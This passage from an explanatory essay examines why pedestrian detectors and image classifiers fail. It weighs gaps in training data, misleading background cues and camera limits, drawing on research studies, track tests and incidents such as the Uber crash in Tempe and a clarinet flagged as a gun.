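Newer public datasets have improved on this point. CityPersons, by Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), adds labels for about 35,000 people to 5,000 street images from 27 cities, most of them German. The images show streets by day, in reasonable weather, from spring to autumn, so they probably include few of the winter coats that worried Transport Canada. EuroCity Persons, by Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019), covers 31 cities in 12 European countries, by day and night in all four seasons, with more than 238,000 labelled people.

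Neither dataset has labels for clothing. The CityPersons labels distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, seated people and people in unusual postures. The EuroCity Persons labels also record which way people face and how much of them is hidden. Clothing varies in these datasets only because the images come from different places and seasons. Winter images include coats, for example, but the datasets may not include any firefighters, and all the images come from Europe.

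Nobody can say how much is missing without clothing labels, but a rough estimate would be easy with them. In 1953, I. J. Good published a formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind that hasn't occurred yet. The estimate is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of observations. In the example above, 81 looks appear once among 100,000 people, which gives 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200. This matches the direct calculation, but the formula doesn't require a list of the missing looks.

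Companies can also search their recordings for rare scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published 4,021 segments of Waymo's driving, about 12 hours in all, selected for situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is the share of driving time that these situations take up together, finding 12 hours of them would require at least 40,000 hours of recordings. Few organisations outside the industry have that much.

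### Bridegrooms, soap and missing countries

Pedestrian datasets lack clothing labels, so the best evidence that gaps in training data cause errors comes from comparisons between countries. Clothes and household goods differ from country to country, and image collections contain far more images from some countries than others.

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues examined ImageNet and Open Images, two large collections that researchers commonly use to train image classifiers. They could identify the country for only some of the pictures. Of those, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In both collections, about 1% came from China and 2% from India.

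They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of their own communities that matched certain labels. For "bridegroom", classifiers trained on either collection gave these pictures much lower scores than the standard test pictures. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. Pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan also scored less consistently than pictures from the United States and Australia. Some other labels gave similar results in every country, as expected if only unfamiliar appearances cause errors.

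Shankar and colleagues found one result that fits this explanation less well. They used maps that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a classification. Most of the wrong labels were for kinds of clothing, yet in every case they checked, the maps highlighted the man's face. Such maps are only a rough guide to what a model relies on, but the result makes it uncertain whether unfamiliar wedding clothes alone caused the errors. The tests probably also understate the gap, because the search tools used to find the pictures rely partly on image classifiers, which tend to miss the pictures that are hardest to classify.

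In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues repeated the comparison with household objects. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, to test five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. Human annotators checked whether any of a system's first five answers was right. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes with one above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. For a picture of soap in a Nepalese home, the services suggested cheese, bread and other food.

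DeVries and colleagues traced part of the gap to the way researchers build image collections. Researchers usually start from a list of English words and search the web for matching pictures, but searching for the Hindi word for "wedding" or "spices" returns pictures that look quite different. A collection can therefore have thousands of wedding pictures and still lack most of the ways a wedding can look. DeVries and colleagues also noticed that objects turn up in unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom, which could cause errors even when the object itself looks familiar.

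Some of the errors are disagreements about names. A Dollar Street picture labelled "bed" may show a straw mat, and a model that answers "mat" has recognised the object correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore adds a second label for what the picture shows and a description of what the object is for. Differences in naming can't easily explain an error on a bar of soap that looks like cheese.

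Later studies found that the gap persists in newer models. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues tested CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Its accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes. This doesn't mean the gap has grown since 2019, because the two studies scored answers differently. According to *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), progress on ImageNet had improved results on standard benchmarks 2.5 times as much as results across countries. *STAMP* (2026) still found that better models gain more accuracy on pictures from richer homes than on those from poorer ones.

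Gustafson and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the coverage explanation, that models do badly on classes with few training images. The correlation between a class's number of training images and a model's accuracy on it was weak, below 0.25 for every model they checked. But a class can have many images that all look alike, and ten thousand images of leather sofas don't help a model much in recognising a sofa under a patterned blanket.

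A second analysis tests the explanation more directly. Annotators compared each Dollar Street picture with three typical pictures of the same object and recorded how it differed, for instance in colour, texture or background. Accuracy dropped three times as much between rich and poor homes in the quarter of classes whose appearance varied most with income as in the quarter that varied least. This supports the idea that unfamiliar appearances cause the errors, but the test is slightly circular. The "typical" pictures were those that a standard classifier had recognised with the most confidence, so an atypical picture is partly by definition one that is difficult for a model to recognise.

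Texture stood out among the differences because annotators marked it for 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes but only 2.0% from high-income homes, and it was one of the features most strongly associated with errors. When Gustafson and colleagues tried a model trained to depend less on texture, accuracy rose by 4.1% on the low-income pictures marked for texture. This improvement came from changing how the model learns, without adding pictures from poorer homes, so missing examples can't be the whole explanation.

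All these studies tested classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, rather than detectors, which have to find a pedestrian in a street. Errors were more common where training pictures were scarce, as the explanation predicts, but countries also differ in other ways. The most convincing test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the missing pictures, and compare the results on people in clothes similar to those in the pictures and on people in quite different clothes.

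### A woman with a bicycle and Marines in disguise

Two well-known failures often serve as examples of missing training data, and both turn out to be more complicated.

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away. The software then switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road until it was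 too late.

The crash gives the coverage explanation some support, because a person pushing a bicycle combines two familiar classes, and a system trained on enough such people might have settled on one label. But people push bicycles every day, so the look is hardly rare, and the NTSB didn't trace the unstable labels to the training images. It found that Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and it named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. A car that slowed down for any large object it couldn't identify, as Waymo says its cars do, could have used what the sensors had already picked up to avoid the pedestrian without the right label.

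The other case comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days improving its detector while a squad of Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked covered in branches to look like a fir tree.

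The engineers had collected plenty of images of the same Marines, but only of them walking in ordinary uniform. The somersaults are the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because the Marines' clothes and bodies hadn't changed and only their movement was new. The box is weaker evidence because it hid most of the features that make a person recognisable, so even a detector with perfect coverage of human bodies would have had little to detect. Scharre tells the story as an anecdote, without miss rates, and the Marines were looking for gaps in the detector, which ordinary pedestrians don't do. Still, the story shows that a week of collecting images gives little protection against new tricks, since images of somersaults wouldn't have helped the detector find the Marine disguised as a fir tree.

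### Rare looks have no end

The main objection to solving the problem by collecting more images is that rarer looks will still be missing. A dataset large enough to include looks worn by 1 person in 50,000 can still miss those worn by 1 in 500,000, and new looks keep appearing. Each look can also appear in many settings. If each of 300 outfits needed its own examples in five kinds of light and ten postures, a dataset would have to cover 15,000 combinations, even without varying distance or background. For household objects, DeVries and colleagues proposed sampling more countries and searching in more languages, but expected that models would also have to become better at learning from a few examples.

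Supporters of collecting more images can reply that a model doesn't need an example of every look, because it generalises from related ones. A detector trained on people in red, blue and green coats will probably find someone in an orange coat. SMIRK's developers relied on this when they trained their detector on only a few human figures. The daytime track tests, in which colour mattered little, are consistent with this argument. The arithmetic above counts looks missing from the training data, and the number of people the detector misses may be much smaller. Tests are needed to show how far adding images helps with looks that are still missing.

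The reply supports adding training images as a remedy, but it weakens the claim that missing examples caused the failures. If models generalise well from related looks, they should fail mostly on people who look like nothing in the training images, such as those dressed as a fir tree or the planet Jupiter. Kidd and Spivey's mannequin looked like an ordinary adult in black on a lit pedestrian crossing, yet adding reflective strips to its clothes was enough to stop the Mazda from braking. The strips left the body's outline almost unchanged. Blaming missing examples therefore also requires assuming that the detector's rule depended on something the strips disturbed, and that more images of reflective clothing would have taught it a different rule.

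## The explanation from misleading cues

A car's detector may be trained on images that show thousands of reflective surfaces but nobody wearing reflective strips. On a dark road, most things that reflect headlamps are signs, marker posts and number plates. The detector could therefore learn that a bright band means "not a person", and strips on a pedestrian's sleeves would then make it less likely to detect the pedestrian. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Honda or the Mazda that Kidd and Spivey tested, but it is the kind of failure to expect if models rely on features that merely accompany an object or its absence. More images from the same streets would not help, because they would reinforce the same link.

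### When two cues disagree

Suppose a model has to decide whether a box contains a person, and half of the boxes do. The core cue, the outline of a body, agrees with the correct label 90% of the time, and the accompanying cue, pavement under the feet, agrees with it 95% of the time. For a given label, an error in one cue doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

The weight of each cue as evidence is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right:

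$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.9.$$

The weights add up when the cues agree and partly cancel when they conflict. Since the pavement's weight (2.9) is larger than the outline's (2.2), the best possible classifier for this data follows the pavement whenever the two conflict. The cues conflict in 14% of all cases, made up of 9.5% where the pavement is right and 4.5% where the outline is right, so following the outline in these cases would add errors.

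The trouble starts when the link between people and pavement changes:

| Link between pavement and people | Best rule for the training data | Outline only |
|---|---|---|
| as in training | 95% | 90% |
| gone | 50% | 90% |
| reversed | 5% | 90% |

Training worked correctly here. A model that relied on the outline would make twice as many errors as one that relied on the misleading cue, both on the training images and on test images from the same source, so developers comparing the two would choose the one that later fails.

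The outline still affects how confident the classifier is. It gives a person with a clear outline a probability of 171/172 (99.4%) on pavement, but only 9/28 (32%) off it. If a detector's scores behaved like these probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would delete the box around the person off the pavement, even though the outline was equally clear.

The balance between the cues also depends on how well the camera picks up the body. If the outline is right 99% of the time in daylight, its weight is 4.6, which is more than the pavement's. If it is right only 80% of the time in the dark, its weight drops to 1.4, which is less than the pavement's. A model could therefore rely on the body in daylight and on the other cues at night. AAA's Accord, which braked for a pedestrian target in work clothes by day but not in the dark, fits this pattern, though it fits the other explanations too.

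### Why a perfect core cue may not be enough

The calculation works because the outline is wrong one time in ten. But a cow's outline nearly always identifies it as a cow, and an ideal classifier would have no use for the grass if the outline were always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that models rely on backgrounds even in tasks where the outline is this reliable, so the reason must lie in how training works.

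One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that fits. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling swans from bears. Colour is a simple cue that works except for polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. They measured a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes.

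To test for the bias, they built pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every picture in the first class had a zero and a car, and every picture in the second had a one and a truck. Either part was enough to sort the pictures almost perfectly, and one of the networks reached 95.4% with only the vehicles. But all four networks they trained on the combined pictures used only the digits. Replacing the vehicles at random didn't change the networks' scores, whereas replacing the digits at random made them no better than chance.

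This bias can lead networks to use a simple cue even when more complex ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex ones that were always right. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy. With the simple cue added, they followed it and scored about 95%, and when the researchers randomised that cue, accuracy fell to 50%. These figures match those in the pavement example, but here the training data also contained cues that were always right.

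It is less certain how far this applies to photographs of streets. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the misleading cues in real images are also the simple ones. That seems reasonable for grey pavement and a moving human body, but they did not test it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to define a "feature" in a real picture. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far smaller than a car's detector. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can harm some groups even when the training data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for a model to learn. If that holds for clothing, a detector trained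 on equal numbers of people with and without reflective strips might still detect one group better than the other.

### Two ways for a background to slip in

Nagarajan and colleagues went further by studying the case where the core cue is both perfect and simple. For example, most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions of each kind. They found two separate reasons why linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, still learn to use the background.

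The first, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew, comes from the size of the weights. Given enough time, the usual training method moves towards the classifier that separates all the training examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. The researchers found that separating pictures by the core cue alone takes larger weights as the number of pictures grows, probably because larger sets include more difficult examples. Using the background to sort the many ordinary pictures allows smaller weights, because the core cue is then needed only for the few exceptions, and separating a few pictures takes only small weights.

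Let $r$ be the size of the core-cue weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight $w$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.04$, for example, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Every training picture must score at least 1 on the correct side, and swapping a cow's grass for sand lowers its score by at least $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. A cow that scored exactly 1 therefore drops to $-0.2$ or below and is classified as a camel. When the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the upper limit on the background's weight is zero, so the background no longer helps.

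The second reason, the statistical skew, comes from the order in which a model learns things during training. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps move each weight in proportion to how well its cue agrees with the labels on average. If the core cue is always right, the push on its weight is 1. If the background agrees 95% of the time, the push is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. A cow on grass then scores $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and a cow on sand $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The model still classifies the cow on sand correctly, but the score is so low that a shadow or a blurred leg could change the answer.

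Further training reduces the background's relative influence extremely slowly. The influence is proportional to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

One experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues is especially useful for separating this explanation from the one about missing examples. They made two copies of a set of pictures and added an extra feature, such as a coloured line, which matched the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the added feature than networks trained on equal numbers of each. The two training sets contained the same distinct pictures, so they had identical coverage and differed only in their proportions.

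Another of their results resembles the finding about reflective strips. They added a line to every training picture, regardless of its class, so the line carried no information about the label. When they made the line brighter in the test pictures to imitate a camera fault, a network's accuracy fell by 27% or more. The experiment used small pictures sorted into ten classes, so it supports few conclusions about cars, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that no single mechanism explains all such failures.

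### Animals in unfamiliar places

The theory matters because models trained on ordinary photographs depend on an object's surroundings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on pictures of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for one picture of a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

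To measure this properly, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at each location hardly changes. They used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained the models on images from ten locations, then tested them on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations.

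| Task | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal in the whole image (error) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Naming it in an image cropped to the animal (error) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Finding the animal in a single frame (average precision) | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| Finding it, using the most confident frame of a sequence (average precision) | 84.8% | 84.1% |

The error in naming animals more than doubled at new locations. The mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, so it doesn't explain the increase. Using all the training images from each location instead of half raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Such a small gain from more pictures of the same scenes is what one would expect if models tie animals to particular scenes.

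But the second row of the table is hard to explain by background alone, because cropping removes most of the background and the error still more than doubled. New places also differ in lighting, camera and viewing angle, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from the background. Beery and colleagues also expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten training locations, as a supporter of better coverage would predict.

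The detection results matter more for braking systems, which mainly have to find a person. A change of place reduced the detector's ability to find animals much less than it reduced the ability to name them, and the drop in detection almost disappeared when the detector could use its most confident frame from a short sequence. Extra frames may help cars less, because a pedestrian's surroundings often stay the same, while an animal may step out from behind a bush. Researchers still use these images, including in *WildIng* (2026), which tests wildlife recognition across regions as different as the African savanna and the American Southwest.

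### Swapping the background

To isolate the background's effect, researchers have to change the background and keep the object the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs from nine broad classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They put a dog, for example, on the background of another dog picture in one set of images and on a background from a randomly chosen class in the other. Both sets had the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

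The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on the full ImageNet collection, and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on pictures from the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a model answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because they searched for the most harmful background. In ordinary photographs, the background rarely caused an error that the model would not have made from the object alone.

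Larger training sets raised accuracy on every kind of test picture, but the gap stayed almost the same, even though the largest set was sixteen times the size of the smallest. This counts against the simplest form of the coverage explanation. Training on objects with random backgrounds closed the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on normal pictures. Models trained on full ImageNet depended less on backgrounds, but the reason remained unclear, because neither the number of pictures nor the finer division into classes explained much of the difference.

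### Waterbirds

The best-known test of background reliance is a picture version of the pavement example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird in a forest.

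A network with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, or accuracy on the one of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. The average barely reflects this because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of that set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points.

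The network had classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds against forest. It had evidently learned those particular pictures without learning to ignore the forest background. This is hard to describe as missing data in the usual sense, because the training set had over a thousand waterbirds and more than three thousand forest backgrounds, and only the combination was rare. But 56 pictures are not many, and a supporter of the coverage explanation can fairly say that the network needed more examples of the combination.

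Two variations of the experiment fit the theory of skews, which came later. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after a single pass through the training pictures and 60.0% after 300 passes, as expected if the network learns to use the background first and corrects the mistake slowly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights and a lower learning rate, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, which fits the idea that a rule based on the background can use smaller weights. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both variations. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on waterbirds on land, so the network was close to such a rule after one pass.

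Waterbirds became a standard benchmark for methods that try to repair this fault, and some do much better on it. But *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the methods it compared had notably lower worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the rare group changed. A method can therefore handle an unusual background but still fail on an unfamiliar bird, so the coverage problem remains. The paper also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so figures from the original version are best treated as approximate.

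### Thirty-five models in 2026

These experiments compare a matching background with a mismatched one, but in real scenes the mismatch is usually a matter of degree. A pedestrian is slightly unusual in a car park and much more unusual on a motorway. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) therefore varied the degree of mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with image-editing software and inserted other objects, which ranged from closely related to the original to unrelated.

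Accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related, and was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar. All 35 models followed this trend, including recent designs and CLIP, whose training on image captions might have been expected to help. Reliance on backgrounds therefore extends beyond the networks that researchers tested in 2018 and 2020.

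Six representative models named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The models' true accuracy from backgrounds may be somewhat lower, because software that fills the hole left by an object can leave hints about what was there. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because a program that has learned where insects sit might put one back on the flower.

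Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one model, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches and then combines them into one answer. In some failures, many patches pointed to the right object, but the background outweighed them in the final answer. A simple method that re-ranked the answers using the patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, though only on the images they used to develop it. Most of the decline, however, came from images in which few patches pointed to the object. In those cases, the unusual background seems to have stopped the model from picking up the object.

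Two details limit how far this finding applies to streets. Natural scenes caused most of the interference. On some backgrounds, more often those with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. The steady decline appeared when the researchers measured relatedness by how vision models group classes, but not when they measured it by the meaning of words, so a background that seems odd to people won't necessarily confuse a model.

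None of these studies tested pedestrian detectors. The closest evidence from track tests is Transport Canada's finding that most cars hit the mannequin more often with snow behind it. This could be because the detectors rely on ordinary road surroundings, or because their training images included little snow.

### Context is evidence too

Accompanying cues can also help recognition. A person who noticed a blurred upright shape on a pavement would rightly guess that it was a pedestrian. Models benefit from context too, as the same experiments show. Bersch and colleagues found that putting objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues found that a standard model needed the background to get about 35% of their test pictures right. They note that humans also use context, and that it may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.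 A detector without any context might miss more people than it saved, especially at night.

The two-cue example shows when this defence holds. Following the pavement gives 95% accuracy where the link holds and 50% where it is gone. Following the outline gives 90% everywhere. If the link is gone in a share $q$ of cases, the pavement is the better guide as long as

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q > 0.90,$$

which means $q$ below 1/9, or about 11%. If the link is reversed in those cases instead of gone, the limit is about 5.6%. Most cars probably spend most of their time in places where the usual links hold, so on average the defence is a good one.

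But an average is the wrong measure for a safety system. The rule that works best on the training data misses every person who isn't on pavement, however clear their outline, so its errors fall on the same people each time. Uber's designers had built a similar assumption, about marked crossings, into the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

So detectors should still use context, but only to help identify an object when its outline is doubtful, not to overrule a clear outline. The right weight for context depends on where the system will run. If the developers of the pavement detector expected the link to hold only 75% of the time in use, the pavement's weight would be $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and the outline would decide every case where the two conflicted. Ordinary training can't make this adjustment because it sets the weight from the training images.

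### A clarinet in Florida

An accompanying cue can also cause a false alarm if it appears without the object. On 9 December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a security system flagged a pupil's clarinet as a gun. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the pupil was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. According to the police report described in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the pupil wore camouflage clothes and a tactical vest and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

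The software, made by ZeroEyes, scans video for objects that look like weapons. When it finds one, an employee checks the image before the company sends an alert. The employee who checked the clarinet image therefore also missed the error. Police learned during the search that, on closer review, the "rifle" was probably a band instrument.

The two news reports don't show whether the costume caused the false detection. A model trained on pictures of armed people could easily learn to associate camouflage with rifles, and that association would mislead it on a dress-up day, when pupils wear camouflage without carrying guns. But neither report gives the software's confidence score or a result for the same pupil in ordinary clothes, and a long dark tube held at the shoulder may have been enough. The Washington Post also mentions that a different company's system mistook a bag of crisps for a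 gun that October. It doesn't mention a costume in that case, so such software can fail without one.

The costume may have influenced the employee more than it influenced the software. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", a judgement about the whole person, not just the object. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a reviewer who learns that a computer has found a gun, and that seconds may matter, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. Alaimo denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not to. By that standard, the costume was legitimate evidence and the false alarm was an acceptable result of acting on it, but for a school that result includes armed officers searching for a child in fancy dress.

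### A linesman in Inverness

The football case is even less certain. On 24 October 2020, the Scottish club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match against Ayr United with an unmanned camera from the company Pixellot. The camera repeatedly turned away from the ball and followed a linesman with a bald head. NDTV's *AI Camera Ruins Football Game By Mistaking Referee's Bald Head For Ball* (2020) recounts that the club had advertised the camera's "ball-tracking technology". PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee’s Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020) includes a viewer's post saying that the commentator had to apologise.

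The Inverness Courier reported in *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* that viewers missed some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal. It added that the ball was light-coloured and the autumn sun was shining on the linesman's head. One fan wanted the camera moved to the other side of the pitch to avoid the glare. The Scottish league mentioned only "a few brief instances of wandering cameras" and said Pixellot was working on a fix.

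Viewers and the commentator saw the camera follow the linesman, but the reason is inferred from what they saw. None of these reports includes a technical explanation from Pixellot. The obvious guess is that the tracker searched for something small, round and bright, and the linesman's sunlit head matched. A linesman also keeps level with play, so his head may often have been roughly where the ball could have been, which would have made a false match more likely.

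If the tracker mistook the head for the ball because both are round, though, the case is at least as good an example of using too little context as of using too much. Roundness is a property of the ball itself, so the tracker was using a core cue, but a weak one because heads share it. The surroundings could have corrected the mistake, since a round object on a man's shoulders is usually a head.

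## The explanation from cameras and test mannequins

On this view, the fault lies more in the sensors and the tests than in the model. A detector can only use what the camera records, so if the camera loses part of a person's body, the car may fail to brake even though its model has learned to recognise people well. If carmakers develop and test their systems with one mannequin in one outfit, they may never notice the problem.

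Several track results support this explanation. AAA's Accord failed to detect the mannequin in work clothes only at night, when headlamps light up the reflective material. The CR-V and the CX-5 braked harder for a mannequin in black when the testers switched to high beams, which changed the light but not the software. Kidd and Spivey also cite earlier research in which cars braked later and less in the dark with low beams than by day or with high beams.

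They suggest that the cars may have registered the strips on black clothes as "a segmented form" instead of a whole person. They conclude, without settling which, that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection software is too brittle to cope with how much pedestrians vary.

### From headlamp to image

Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, so little of it reaches the camera. A retroreflective strip contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send most of the light back in a narrow cone around the lamp. If a headlamp puts $E$ lux on both surfaces, their brightness is

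$$L_{\text{cloth}} = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}, \qquad L_{\text{strip}} = R E,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light the cloth reflects and $R$ measures how strongly the strip sends light back. The strip is therefore $\pi R/\rho$ times as bright as the cloth.

$R$ drops steeply as the angle between lamp and viewer grows. Standards for safety clothing typically require an $R$ of at least 330 at 0.2° but only 25 at 1°. A camera behind the windscreen sits roughly 0.9 m from each headlamp, so the angle is 0.2° for a pedestrian 250 m away and 1° for one 50 m away. At 50 m, a strip that just meets the standard is about 1,600 times as bright as black cloth that reflects 5% of the light, but only about 100 times as bright as white cloth that reflects 80%. This gives some physical support to Kidd and Spivey's suggestion that strips might do less harm on bright work clothes than on black ones.

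Low beams also light a pedestrian unevenly, because they send most of their light downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. Strips on trousers therefore shine more than strips on a chest. This could be why strips near the ground do the most harm, as ADAC suspects. It also fits the results for the CX-5, which braked for the reflective jacket but not for strips along the limbs, though not those for the CR-V, which didn't slow for the jacket either.

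Each pixel in a camera collects light for a fraction of a second and turns plain white once it is full. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record in one picture. With a range of 1,000 to 1, no single exposure could capture both the strips and the black cloth. A long exposure would turn the strips into white patches that may spill into neighbouring pixels, while a short one would lose the cloth in noise.

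Car cameras avoid this problem by combining several exposures, and manufacturers advertise brightness ranges of around a million to one, which is more than enough here. But software often then compresses the picture to 256 levels of brightness. If the strip is at the top level, 255, a proportional scale puts the cloth at 0.16, which rounds to black. The usual correction curve, which brightens dark areas, would put the cloth at about 9, perhaps no brighter than the road behind it. Either way, the picture could show bright strips with almost nothing visible between them.

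This is only conjecture about the cars that failed, and there is good reason to doubt it. In a camera with 20 pixels per degree, Kidd and Spivey's 3 cm strips would be one or two pixels wide at 25 m, on a person about 80 pixels tall. If the camera sets its exposure by the average brightness of the scene, so few pixels would hardly change the exposure, and the body would look much the same with or without the strips.

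The CX-5's results under street lighting also cast doubt on the camera explanation. Street lamps brighten the clothes but not the strips, which reflect that light back up towards the lamps. If the headlamps contribute 5 lux, adding 20 lux of street lighting cuts the ratio from 1,600 to about 300. Under that lighting the car braked hard for plain black clothes, so its camera must have recorded enough of the body to detect it. The camera explanation therefore requires a few narrow strips to have hidden a body that was visible without them.

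Images from the car's own camera could settle this. If the pixels between the strips were as clear as without them, the fault would lie in the software. Kidd and Spivey filmed the road ahead with a separate video camera, but it had its own exposure settings, so its footage can't show what the detector received.

### When radar and camera must agree

Two of the three cars in those tests also had radar, which uses radio waves to measure objects' distance and speed. Radar works in the dark and doesn't depend on the colour of clothes, so it should have detected the mannequin in any of the outfits. Kidd and Spivey don't say which two cars had it, but Subaru's system is known for using a pair of cameras, which suggests that they were the Honda and the Mazda. If so, the Subaru was the only car that almost always stopped, and it did so without radar.

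This makes sense if the car needs its camera to confirm what the radar has found, as the simulated system SMIRK does. Radar alone is poor at identifying objects, and a car that braked for every echo would stop for bins and metal covers in the road.

Suppose the radar registers 95% of pedestrians, and the camera recognises 90% of them in plain clothes but only 5% in reflective strips. Suppose also that each sensor wrongly reports a pedestrian for one harmless object in a thousand, and that the two make their errors independently:

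| Rule for braking | Plain clothes | Reflective strips | False alarms per million harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 86% | 5% | 1 |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.5% | 95% | about 2,000 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why engineers would accept the first rule. It prevents nearly all needless emergency stops and has little downside as long as the camera works well. But when the camera fails, a good radar can't make up for it. Real systems can also use rules in between, such as accepting a lower confidence score from the camera when the radar has tracked something moving into the car's path.

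The full chain from headlamp to collision therefore mixes facts with guesses:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Strips far outshine dark cloth in headlamps | established physics, though the ratio varies with distance and angle |
| The camera loses the body between the strips | possible, unconfirmed for any tested car |
| The detector scores the fragments too low | Kidd and Spivey's tentative suggestion |
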